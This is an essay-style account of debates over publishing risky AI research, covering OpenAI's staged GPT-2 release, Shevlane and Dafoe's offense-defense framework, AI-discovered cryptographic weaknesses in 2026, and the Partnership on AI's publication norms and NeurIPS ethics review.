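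OpenAI's handling of the press gave the second complaint some support. It let selected news outlets try a demonstration while outside researchers had only the small model. The Next Web criticised it for sending journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, which encouraged headlines about a program too dangerous to release. OpenAI's representatives replied that they were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2. This is consistent with the February announcement, but it weakens the case for withholding GPT-2. The Charter shows that OpenAI had this concern before the launch, though it doesn't rule out that some people at the company welcomed the attention.

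Others objected that the delay was futile, since the people most worth stopping could build the model themselves. Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was by a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, for which $100,000 is a small sum. Withholding the weights would not stop such a government, but would keep the model from small organisations that might help to expose the campaign. OpenAI replied that it was buying time, which is reasonable up to a point. Howard also valued the time, and compared a release without warning to a "zero-day" attack, in which criminals exploit a software flaw before anyone can prepare. A spammer would also have been less likely than a government to spend $50,000 on a copy, so even a temporary barrier could have hindered spammers.

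The complaint about open science has held up better, since outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results or build on its best model. OpenAI gave them the paper, the smaller models and about 250,000 sample texts per model and setting, while its chosen partners could use the full version. The public material was enough for research on detection and bias, but less useful for repeating the training. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to get details from OpenAI's researchers, without success.

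When the full model came out in November, Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI had released "all associated code", but Gokaslan said in 2023 that it had never released the training code or the dataset. OpenWebText, the substitute dataset he made with Cohen, had become a standard resource by then, with about 1.2 million downloads from Hugging Face in February 2023 alone. Withholding the data was the longest-lasting restriction on GPT-2, but it had the weakest safety case because it did little to prevent misuse once anyone could download the full model.

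### What could the delay show?

OpenAI's finding of no misuse is weak evidence about the full model, because the public did not have that model while OpenAI was monitoring for misuse. From May to August people could download only the two smallest versions, and the 774-million-parameter version had been out for eleven weeks when OpenAI reported in November. Supporters and opponents of the delay would both have expected this finding, since it could mean either that the delay had worked or that there had been nothing to prevent.

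OpenAI also did not say in advance how much misuse would have made it stop. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans. It later learned that extremists could fine-tune the model and that readers found its text convincing, but it still released the full model because it had seen no actual misuse and the full model added little to the previous version. Those may have been good reasons, but without a threshold, outsiders could not tell what result would have led OpenAI to withhold the full model.

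The years after November 2019 are a better test, since anyone could then use the full model. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, concluded that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. Clark, who now works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, co-wrote the February announcement, so he was criticising his own work. If the full model did little harm when it was freely available, it would probably have done little nine months earlier. The comparison is imperfect because by November people had been warned and had some detection tools, but those tools were too weak to make much difference.

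The staged release led to the partners' research, the sharing agreement and a joint project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, and an immediate release might not have produced these. They are benefits of studying a model before release, even if GPT-2 was harmless.

### Later judgements

Clark thought OpenAI had foreseen the right kinds of misuse but had misjudged their timing and, so far, their severity. It had imagined what a malicious organisation with OpenAI's own skills would do, and few such organisations exist. Misuse became common only when simple products such as ChatGPT let unskilled people use the technology. He thought the most disruptive use was people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. OpenAI similarly found, over two years of selling access to its later models, that misuse often took different forms from those it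 had feared most.

He also regretted that OpenAI had not run an experiment for each danger it named. Its experiment on fake news gave that part of the discussion some evidence, but it had nothing comparable on impersonation. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That explanation fits the Brown students, who set out to show that the delay was pointless, better than it fits the groups that copied the model and kept it to themselves.

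Clark's last argument was that nobody can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper in five years. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at up to $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how cheap the smallest version had become. This is a strong argument against withholding a model permanently, but OpenAI only delayed the release. The value of a nine-month delay depends on what people can do in that time. Solaiman (2023) noted that staged release still had supporters but no standard length, and that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

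OpenAI revised its account of the release in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers learn by releasing each system and watching how people use it. Brundage, who had left the company, accused it of rewriting history, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said that the staged release had followed exactly this gradual approach, and that nobody had based it on expecting a sudden jump. He feared that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

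The record mostly supports Brundage. The February announcement is about fake news and spam, and Clark remembers that he and his colleagues saw GPT-2 as one of a series of models that would steadily improve as they got larger. But Brundage made the process sound more deliberate than it was, since OpenAI announced the stages only after three months of criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the original decision was a mistake, but in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he warned against just concluding that caution had looked silly, without working out exactly what had gone wrong.

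A month after that exchange, OpenAI changed its safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangers it tests for. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Those were among the main dangers that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2.

People brought up GPT-2 again in 2026, when Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw the same publicity routine and pointed out that Anthropic was soon selling a model, with some safeguards added, to anyone who would pay. The Decoder thought the two cases differed because Anthropic had real evidence, since its model had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. A software company can check and repair such a flaw before others learn of it. OpenAI had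 no evidence that specific in February 2019, and it had no equivalent way to protect readers who might believe a fake article.

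## Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders

The argument used to defend releasing Grover and CTRL, that openness helps defenders more than criminals, came from computer security. OpenAI also borrowed from that field when it described the GPT-2 release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In a paper for a conference in February 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether this argument about openness holds for AI. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

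Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, waits for the maker to write a fix (a "patch"), and then publishes the flaw. The wait is often only about a month. Gokaslan, who had built a copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay of several months looked long by comparison. But a month suits software because a patch takes about that long to write, and no similar fix was possible for fake news.

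Shevlane and Dafoe borrowed the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where scholars use it to ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun makes attacking easier than defending. They asked the same question about a piece of knowledge. Others, including the legal scholar Peter Swire, had already asked when governments and companies should reveal their weaknesses. Swire had argued that open software is often safer because flaws are hard to hide and outsiders help fix them, while an army can learn little from outsiders about where it laid its mines.

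The paper covers only deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe thought their approach might extend to accidents, but left out wider effects such as military instability and unemployment. They also left out most of the reasons for publishing science, including economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. Research could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

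### What attackers gain

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a situation Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Attackers with enough expertise and computing power may discover it themselves, and others may learn it from them. How likely this is depends on the kind of knowledge. Many groups can rebuild a model from a paper, but few outside the research community could have come up with the paper's original idea.

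Shevlane and Dafoe answered the objection that a foreign government could build its own GPT-2 by saying that researchers should consider all likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

The other factor for attackers is whether they can absorb and apply the research. They have to come across it and understand it. They may then need equipment, money and skills that the paper does not supply, although in extreme cases it contains everything they need. Attackers can also use defensive research. Someone with a detector for fake text, for instance, can keep rewriting a fake until it passes.

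### The Goldilocks zone

Publishing a discovery most helps attackers who can apply it but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Attackers who could have made the discovery gain little from reading about it, and those who cannot apply it gain nothing.

The zone depends on what researchers publish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 would-be attackers. Ten could make the discovery themselves, 90 more could apply it after reading a paper, and the other 900 could use only a finished tool.

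| What the researchers publish | Attackers who can use the finding | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A paper | 100 | 90 |
| A paper and a finished tool | 1,000 | 990 |

If the ten discoverers would have shared the finding with 30 of the 90, the paper adds only 60 attackers. If the discovery is too hard for any attacker to make, the paper adds all 100. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case". They call the opposite extreme, in which using the knowledge takes almost no skill, the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for novices who run other people's hacking programs.

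Counting attackers can mislead, because some do far more damage than others. Suppose each of the ten discoverers would do 100 units of damage and everyone else one unit each. The ten would do 1,000 units without any publication. Publishing the paper would add 90 units, or 9%, while releasing the tool would add 990, nearly doubling the total. Two people could agree on what each attacker can do and still disagree about the paper, because one fears governments and the other fears ordinary criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe said the potential harm should affect how much weight a decision gets, but gave no method for measuring that harm.

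Shevlane and Dafoe also considered scientific insights, code and trained models separately. A new insight helps skilled teams that had almost reached it. Code helps less skilled people most, since experts can write their own from the paper. A trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one. A researcher can therefore compare several options, such as publishing results without code, or giving a tool only to other scientists. But holding back the code may not work for long, because other people often write their own version after reading the paper.

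### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already have the knowledge being published. In AI, defenders are often large technology companies. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on fighting misuse of its platform. Such a company may be the most likely to discover a useful insight itself, so publishing the insight would help attackers more than it helped the company.

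Publication can also alert defenders to a danger. This helps most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which of them an attacker will find. It helps much less when the misuse is easy to guess without a research paper, such as spammers using a machine that writes text.

Like attackers, defenders have to be able to absorb and apply what they read. Three other factors apply only to them:

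- **Resources for finding solutions.** Publication helps more if it leads many more people or organisations to work on the problem.
- **Whether a solution exists.** Defenders may be able to remove a superficial weakness but not one that is basic to how the system works. Some attacks are also too powerful for any defence, and others are hard to detect.
- **The cost of spreading the solution.** The owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once. Other fixes work only if millions of people change their equipment or their habits.

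Failure on any one of these factors can cancel success on the others. Adding researchers doesn't help if there is no solution to find, and even a good solution achieves little if nobody installs it. Shevlane and Dafoe did not say how to measure the factors or combine them, and they called for more work on both. Careful people can use the framework to identify which facts they disagree about and still reach opposite conclusions about the same paper.

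### Software, viruses, locks and bombs

Nearly every factor favours publishing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install patches automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. So there is a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the maker has had time to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe compared software with three fields where defence is harder.

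Some biological research reveals how to make a dangerous virus. Publishing it can help defenders if scientists can develop a treatment within a reasonable time. But for some viruses, every attempt has failed, so understanding the virus better doesn't protect defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that there was still no vaccine against HIV.

In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key to an office, hotel or block of flats from an ordinary key to one door. Owners could have eliminated the weakness by giving up master keys, but they found them useful, and somebody would have had to change the locks building by building. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, but in his own field, computer security, people expect researchers to publish such weaknesses.

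As a nuclear example, Shevlane and Dafoe imagined scientists in the 1960s publishing research on uranium enrichment. This would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but hardly helped them protect their own, since centrifuge plans don't help anyone build a bunker. They acknowledged that basic facts, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, are useful to defenders, and noted in a footnote that a country with its own bomb may deter an attack. Deterrence, which resembles Brockman's hope for AI, is a more serious exception than a footnote suggests. However, it requires both sides to be able to retaliate and to fear retaliation, and these conditions are rarely met when the attackers are fraudsters.

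### Why AI misuse is hard to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be more like these harder cases than like software flaws. AI does things that normally require a person, such as speaking, writing and playing poker, so an attacker can use it to take a person's place on the phone, on social media or in an online market. The weakness the attacker exploits is then often an ordinary social habit.

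Their main example was a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful and very old habit that no company can remove with a software update. Some researchers had proposed warning the public about machine-written text, but Shevlane and Dafoe replied that constant suspicion is tiring and can lead people to distrust true information as well.

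Detection is a limited defense. Grover's developers removed the fake articles that their detector caught and found that the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker who has the detector can do the same filtering. Even a good detector may be hard to use. To catch imitated voices, a phone company might have to monitor private calls and pay for a lot of computing, and it might sometimes flag innocent conversations.

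This argument relies on examples, not a count of actual misuse, and it applies better to fraud and propaganda than to AI as a whole. It applies less well to models that find software flaws, such as Claude Mythos Preview, because defenders can patch the software. Shevlane and Dafoe expected some such variation and claimed only that AI misuse would be harder to fix on average.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advised researchers to judge a whole line of research, not just the latest paper. People had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but within months other researchers had built models that were easier to steer.

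### "Another group will publish it anyway"

Researchers often say that publishing a risky result does no harm because somebody else will soon publish it, or because it adds little to what is already published. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that "these considerations should be excluded from the decision". They wanted researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

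Suppose five groups are close to the same dangerous result. Each expects the other four to publish and concludes that its own restraint would achieve nothing. All five publish, so each was right about the others, even if they would all have preferred that nobody published. Small contributions create a similar problem, because twenty papers may each add very little but together give attackers a working method.

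The rule only stops researchers from justifying publication by saying that other researchers, such as a team at another university, will soon publish the same finding. Shevlane and Dafoe still wanted them to consider the chance that attackers would make the discovery themselves, which is a legitimate reason to publish.

They gave the rule only a few sentences, and it is open to several objections. The most obvious is that a researcher decides about one paper, not the whole field. If the other four groups are going to publish anyway, withholding the fifth paper prevents no harm, and it may cause some if the fifth group is the only one that would have prepared defences first.

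It is also unclear who belongs to "the whole field". A shared norm restrains only people who accept it, and a company with money at stake or a laboratory in a rival country may not. The question can also be answered either way, since someone who values open science enough will want every group to publish everything.

The rule works least well for research that has already been published. A field can change what its members publish in future, but no policy can withdraw what attackers have already read. Shevlane and Dafoe treated published and future research alike, and so risked blaming a new paper for harm that older ones had already made possible. The marginal-risk framework of 2024 instead compared each release with what was already available.

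The rule against using "someone else will publish it anyway" as an excuse works better for people who write policies than for people deciding a single case. A conference committee should ignore the excuse because its policy will change what others publish. A lone researcher with good evidence that a copy will appear next week should take that into account. But people use the excuse more often than they have good evidence for it. Some groups rebuilt GPT-2 without releasing it, which shows that people who can publish something may choose not to.

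### The attack on HAWK

Cryptographers have argued about disclosure for decades, and two new cases arose from the use of AI in 2026. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. An international team had designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers, and it was still experimental, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a possible standard.

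Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in 60 hours for about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, and cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each added bit doubles the work of breaking a scheme. A fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide that work by about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

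The case for publishing this was very strong. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so even an attacker who fully understood the result had nothing to use it on. The defenders did not know about the weakness, which years of expert review had missed, and they were few and easy to reach. The flaw was too deep for a simple patch, but they could easily abandon the scheme because no user had to replace anything. If the same discovery had come a few years later, after banks and browsers had adopted HAWK, it would have been much harder to handle.

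Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work. The world was replacing its old encryption methods, and AI could test the candidates for new ones before everyone depended on them.

The result looks less harmless when judged as part of the whole line of research, as Shevlane and Dafoe advise. The announcement showed that a model could find a weakness that experts had missed, and roughly what it cost. That helps people who want to attack systems already in use. It also warned the people who maintain those systems, and they had more to do. Anthropic also published an improved attack that day on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack did not affect any system in use either.

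### The findings withheld in December

The later discoveries did concern systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

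Three days earlier the NSA, the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, and two other government offices had confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken any encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

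That condition affects who would gain from the details. Ordinary criminals could not afford the computing, so the Goldilocks zone would mainly contain foreign governments and other rich organisations that lacked the mathematical insight. There are few of them, but they could do great damage, so judging the danger of publishing by their number would badly understate it.

Defenders needed the details much less. A bank can replace an old algorithm without knowing exactly how it fails, so a warning is most of what it needs. A solution also already existed, which is unusual among the cases Shevlane and Dafoe discussed, but it was hard to deploy widely. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, yet they expected to need until the first half of 2027 to move all their own systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of sensitive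 government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Because the fix is so hard to deploy, the problem resembles Blaze's master keys more than a software flaw, and a month's notice would have been far too short.

Publishing a warning without the details also caused problems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a cybersecurity expert, complained that neither the companies nor NIST had said which algorithms were affected, while experts who knew the details had apparently promised to keep them secret. Other people offered hints and guesses. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet company, advised everyone to assume that both main types of web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian feared a rushed replacement, which would cost more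 than a planned one and could knock important systems offline.

Secrecy was also incomplete. One programmer, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred what the hidden discovery might be from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. Foreign intelligence services can read the same guidance. If it is detailed enough for defenders to learn what to replace first, attackers can also use it to learn where to look.

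On 30 November, Anthropic had published other research on lattices, the mathematics behind many of the new post-quantum methods. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says that an attacker would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten today's systems with this research. Publishing it while withholding results that somebody might use against a working system is roughly what Shevlane and Dafoe's framework would recommend.

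### Whether to slow the research

The argument soon moved from whether to publish discoveries to whether to make them. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. VandeHei reported that the government had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

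Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted careful disclosure but opposed slowing research. She welcomed coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she argued that people trust modern cryptography because experts have spent decades trying to break it in public, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. She concluded that a pause would stop legitimate researchers but not adversaries. Fortune, which published her essay, disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

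She argued that attackers might make the discovery themselves, a possibility that Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should count. Soghoian made the same point when he told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Although it sounds similar, this argument differs from the excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe rejected, which was that another group would publish the discovery anyway.

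Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for this view, though they did not say whether they had found the same ones. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and hold for cryptography, secrecy may protect the findings for less time than defenders need to replace the old algorithms. A pause would also make it harder for American researchers to find out what else needs replacing. In their joint statement, the companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". They took this as a reason to replace the old algorithms quickly, not to publish their methods.

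The best argument for a pause is that unpublished findings could be stolen. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and that the companies are responsible for their own security. Shevlane and Dafoe listed discovery, sharing among attackers and publication by others as the main ways for attackers to get unpublished knowledge, but did not mention theft. If findings can be stolen, a laboratory creates some risk by making a discovery even if it never publishes it. The risk of theft is at least as good an argument for better security, which would also protect the findings the companies already have.

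The NSA's proposed first look raises a problem that Shevlane and Dafoe's framework does not cover. They assumed that one can tell attackers from defenders, but the NSA both breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American ones. OpenAI's Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian asked whether the agency had known of the weaknesses all along, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. Giving the NSA the first look would protect the public only if the agency passed on what it learned, including weaknesses it would rather keep for its own use.

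## The Partnership on AI's publication norms and what became of them

Shevlane and Dafoe asked each researcher to decide as if the whole field would do the same. The Partnership on AI had already started to explore whether the field could agree on when to publish. In early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests acted as review panels for an imaginary technology company. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes the exercise. Each panel had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as software that finds security flaws by itself, along with its paper, code, training data and trained model.

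The hosts then surveyed 20 AI researchers. One group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed only that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules. Twenty people are too few to show how common each view was. But opinion on the GPT-2 decision had also split, with many researchers criticising it and people in AI policy mostly welcoming it, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, an article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

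The discussions also lowered expectations of what a review could do. Other laboratories might be close to the same result, so a company that withheld its work might delay that result by only a few months or years. Leibowicz and colleagues suggested considering what defenders could do in that time. Many guests thought it was easier to change a project at the design stage than to argue about publication after finishing it.

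### What the disagreement was about

Two papers from 2019 tried to make the argument less polarised. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) looked at software that generates or alters text, pictures, sound and video. It used voice cloning to trace how research leads to harm. Criminals first have to realise that a cloned voice would help them, then get the skills and equipment to use one, and then make enough money from it to continue. Each step makes the technology harder to contain. The paper called this an "access ratchet" because wider access can rarely be undone.

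The absence of misuse so far is therefore weak evidence of safety. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions on video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Its developers had not released the code. A convenient app could have quickly increased the danger, even without new research.

Ovadya and Whittlestone offered a menu of release options sorted by what researchers release, when, and to whom. A laboratory might wait until somebody else publishes similar work, for example, or review its decision every two months. They were frank about the difficulties:

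- Two harmless papers can be dangerous in combination.
- Research often advances so gradually that nobody can say which step crossed the line.
- The goal of a field may itself be usable as a weapon, since a machine that converses convincingly can comfort people or manipulate them.
- Some groups will ignore any agreement and gain an advantage.

Warnings about misuse can also encourage it. For example, publicity about voice cloning may give fraudsters the idea of using it, but without that publicity telephone companies may see no reason to make caller numbers harder to fake.

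In their second paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), Whittlestone and Ovadya began with the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. Under one principle, access should be restricted when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Under another, AI research should stay open to all. They suspected that most people in this debate value both openness and preventing misuse but hold different beliefs about the world. Some fear misuse more, while others are more afraid that power will be concentrated in a few rich laboratories. People also disagree about whether holding research back works, and about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive and make such habits necessary.

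This helps sort the arguments over GPT-2, where the complaint that withholding the model was futile concerned effectiveness and OpenAI's wish to set an example concerned future needs. But it probably makes the dispute look easier to settle than it was. In its later consultations, the Partnership met researchers who thought they were not responsible for the consequences of their work, and better evidence about risk would not address that view.

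### The six recommendations of May 2021

The Partnership spent two years consulting people, partly through workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It also studied how biologists and computer-security researchers handle dangerous findings. Commenters on its ideas included employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and academics such as Shevlane. The resulting white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), made two recommendations for each of three groups.

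| Who should act | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report more in papers | State the contribution and motive, the possible consequences, and the computing power used |
| Researchers | Make talk about consequences normal | Hold seminars, ask colleagues and people in other disciplines |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier | Raise them while a project is still an idea |
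| Research leaders | Commend people who find problems | Treat spotting a risk as a valuable contribution |
| Conferences and journals | Widen peer review | Judge how well authors have considered consequences |
| Conferences and journals | Review risk separately | Have a mixed group of experts decide what to do about dangerous papers |

The list includes computing power partly because it shows how much an attacker would need to train a similar model. Howard had to estimate that amount for GPT-2 himself.

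The Partnership on AI chose these groups because they were closest to peer review and well represented among the people it had consulted. It largely left out funders, regulators and product managers. It wanted most research published as widely as possible and reserved redaction and staged release for rare cases.

### Rewarding candour

An author who describes a serious misuse gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper, so authors are safer mentioning only mild ones. The Partnership on AI tried to remove this incentive by proposing that reviewers judge the discussion of consequences much as they judge a literature review, by its breadth and quality. A thorough account of an alarming risk would then count in the paper's favour.

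The Partnership gave a separate panel the job of deciding whether a dangerous paper should be published, because technical reviewers know whether an experiment is sound but may know little about fraud or surveillance. If a paper was good enough to accept but posed a significant risk, the panel would look for ways to publish it in some form, perhaps by removing details or giving the code only to vetted people.

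The two ideas depend on each other, because reviewers can reward honesty only if it doesn't count heavily against the paper elsewhere. The Partnership therefore warned the panel not to rely solely on the risks an author had listed. This helps, but an author who expects the panel to read the paper still has some reason not to disclose risks. That reason would disappear only if the panel could find the serious risks without the author's help, but the Partnership thought authors knew their own work best.

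### The marginal capability increase

The Partnership on AI asked researchers to focus on the "marginal capability increase" from their own work and to cite other papers for the general dangers. Otherwise, every paper on face recognition could repeat the same warning about government surveillance without telling readers anything new. A short statement might be enough for a small improvement, but a major advance would need a fuller discussion.

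The Partnership's rule governed only how much an author should write, unlike the marginal-risk framework of 2024. It did not imply that a paper that adds little is safe to publish.

A footnote explains why that inference would be wrong. A small improvement to a technology with well-known harmful uses "could push it past a tipping point" and lead to widespread use. For example, voice cloning might improve a little each year until it can fool a bank. The Partnership left such cases to the separate risk panel, since asking authors to list familiar harms again would achieve little. It made an exception for papers that make a technology vastly easier to use at scale, and said their authors should discuss that effect.

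Such a paper might not reach the panel, because its author writes only one sentence and a citation, the reviewers see a modest technical gain, and nothing prompts anyone to flag it. Somebody would have to follow the whole line of research to catch it. The Partnership suggested that the field consider a standing advisory body like the US board for biosecurity, but it noted that this board had once recommended redacting a piece of research and then changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript.

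### The costs it admitted

The Partnership on AI devoted a chapter to the harm its advice might do. It warned that researchers would lose time and that reviewers were already overstretched. Badly designed rules could become a box-ticking exercise and make people resent the whole subject. Authors might play down their contribution to avoid having to discuss it, or give criminals a list of ideas. Researchers who believed they had checked for dangers might be less alert to the ones they had missed.

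The Partnership also conceded that AI often had no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. Aviation had safety standards and ways of assigning responsibility for accidents, but AI companies had nothing similar, and the Partnership left the product side for later work. This was a large omission, because by 2021 OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3. Shevlane later criticised the publication-norms agenda for concentrating on research papers rather than the more important question of how people get access to models.

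### What authors wrote when NeurIPS asked

NeurIPS had tried part of this before the white paper appeared, requiring every paper in 2020 to include a statement on its broader impact, good and bad. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10% of authors effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

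Authors used more positive words than negative ones, though Ashurst and colleagues called their word count a crude measure. In another of their counts, more relevant to publication norms, "privacy" appeared 403 times and "biases" 334 times, but "malicious" only 113 times in nearly 1,900 statements. Concern about misuse had started the discussion in 2019, but most authors seem to have been thinking of other harms.

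The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which discussed misuse in detail and had authors who worked mainly on such questions. Most researchers had no such help. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey, reported in Abuhamad and Rheault's *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement and almost half had spent less than one. Over 75% of those who had submitted a paper believed reviewers ignored the statements. Almost 90% did not know how reviewers would assess them. People who expect nobody to read a text will not spend long on it, so the results are better evidence of how a first attempt with little guidance went than of what such statements could achieve.

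NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The new checklist asked about limitations, code and data as well as negative effects on society, and authors could answer "no" without being rejected for it. The conference would tell reviewers that authors should be "rewarded, rather than punished" for candour. NeurIPS announced the checklist six weeks before the white paper came out, so the Partnership was partly recommending what the conference had already decided to do.

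From 2021, any discussion of harm counted towards the page limit, unlike the 2020 statement, and this worked against the purpose of the change. NeurIPS added a page to make room for this discussion, but Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could fill that page with anything they liked.

### Ethics review at the conferences

NeurIPS also introduced ethics reviewers in 2020. They examined thirteen papers that year, and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally, according to figures quoted by the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021). In 2021 technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. The conference rejected one paper and conditionally accepted eight, all of which met the conditions. Bengio, Raji and colleagues, in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, called the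 reviews "educational, not prohibitive".

This was only half of the separation the Partnership had recommended. The ethics reviewers were specialists, many from outside machine learning, but they joined the committee judging the paper's merit and took part in the same discussion.

Whether a paper was flagged for ethical problems also depended heavily on luck. To test consistency, NeurIPS had given 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on the first flagged 23 and those on the second flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Late in the process the organisers resorted to keyword searches, which found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Reviewers would have been unlikely to notice a subtle tipping point.

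The system is still in use. The number of flagged papers at NeurIPS rose from 474 in 2022 to 502 in 2023, although their share of submissions fell from 4.37% to 3.77%. The checklist is still compulsory. *FormCoach* (2025), a paper submitted to NeurIPS, reproduces that year's instructions, under which the conference rejects without review any paper that lacks the checklist.

Researchers can fill in a compulsory form without much thought. *ModHiFi* (2025), a paper on modifying trained models, answers "No" to the question on societal impact on the grounds that the research is foundational. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, also answers "No" and explains that it mentions benefits but no harms. Both answers are honest and within the rules, and they may be reasonable for work this abstract, but researchers doing riskier work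 can give the same answer.

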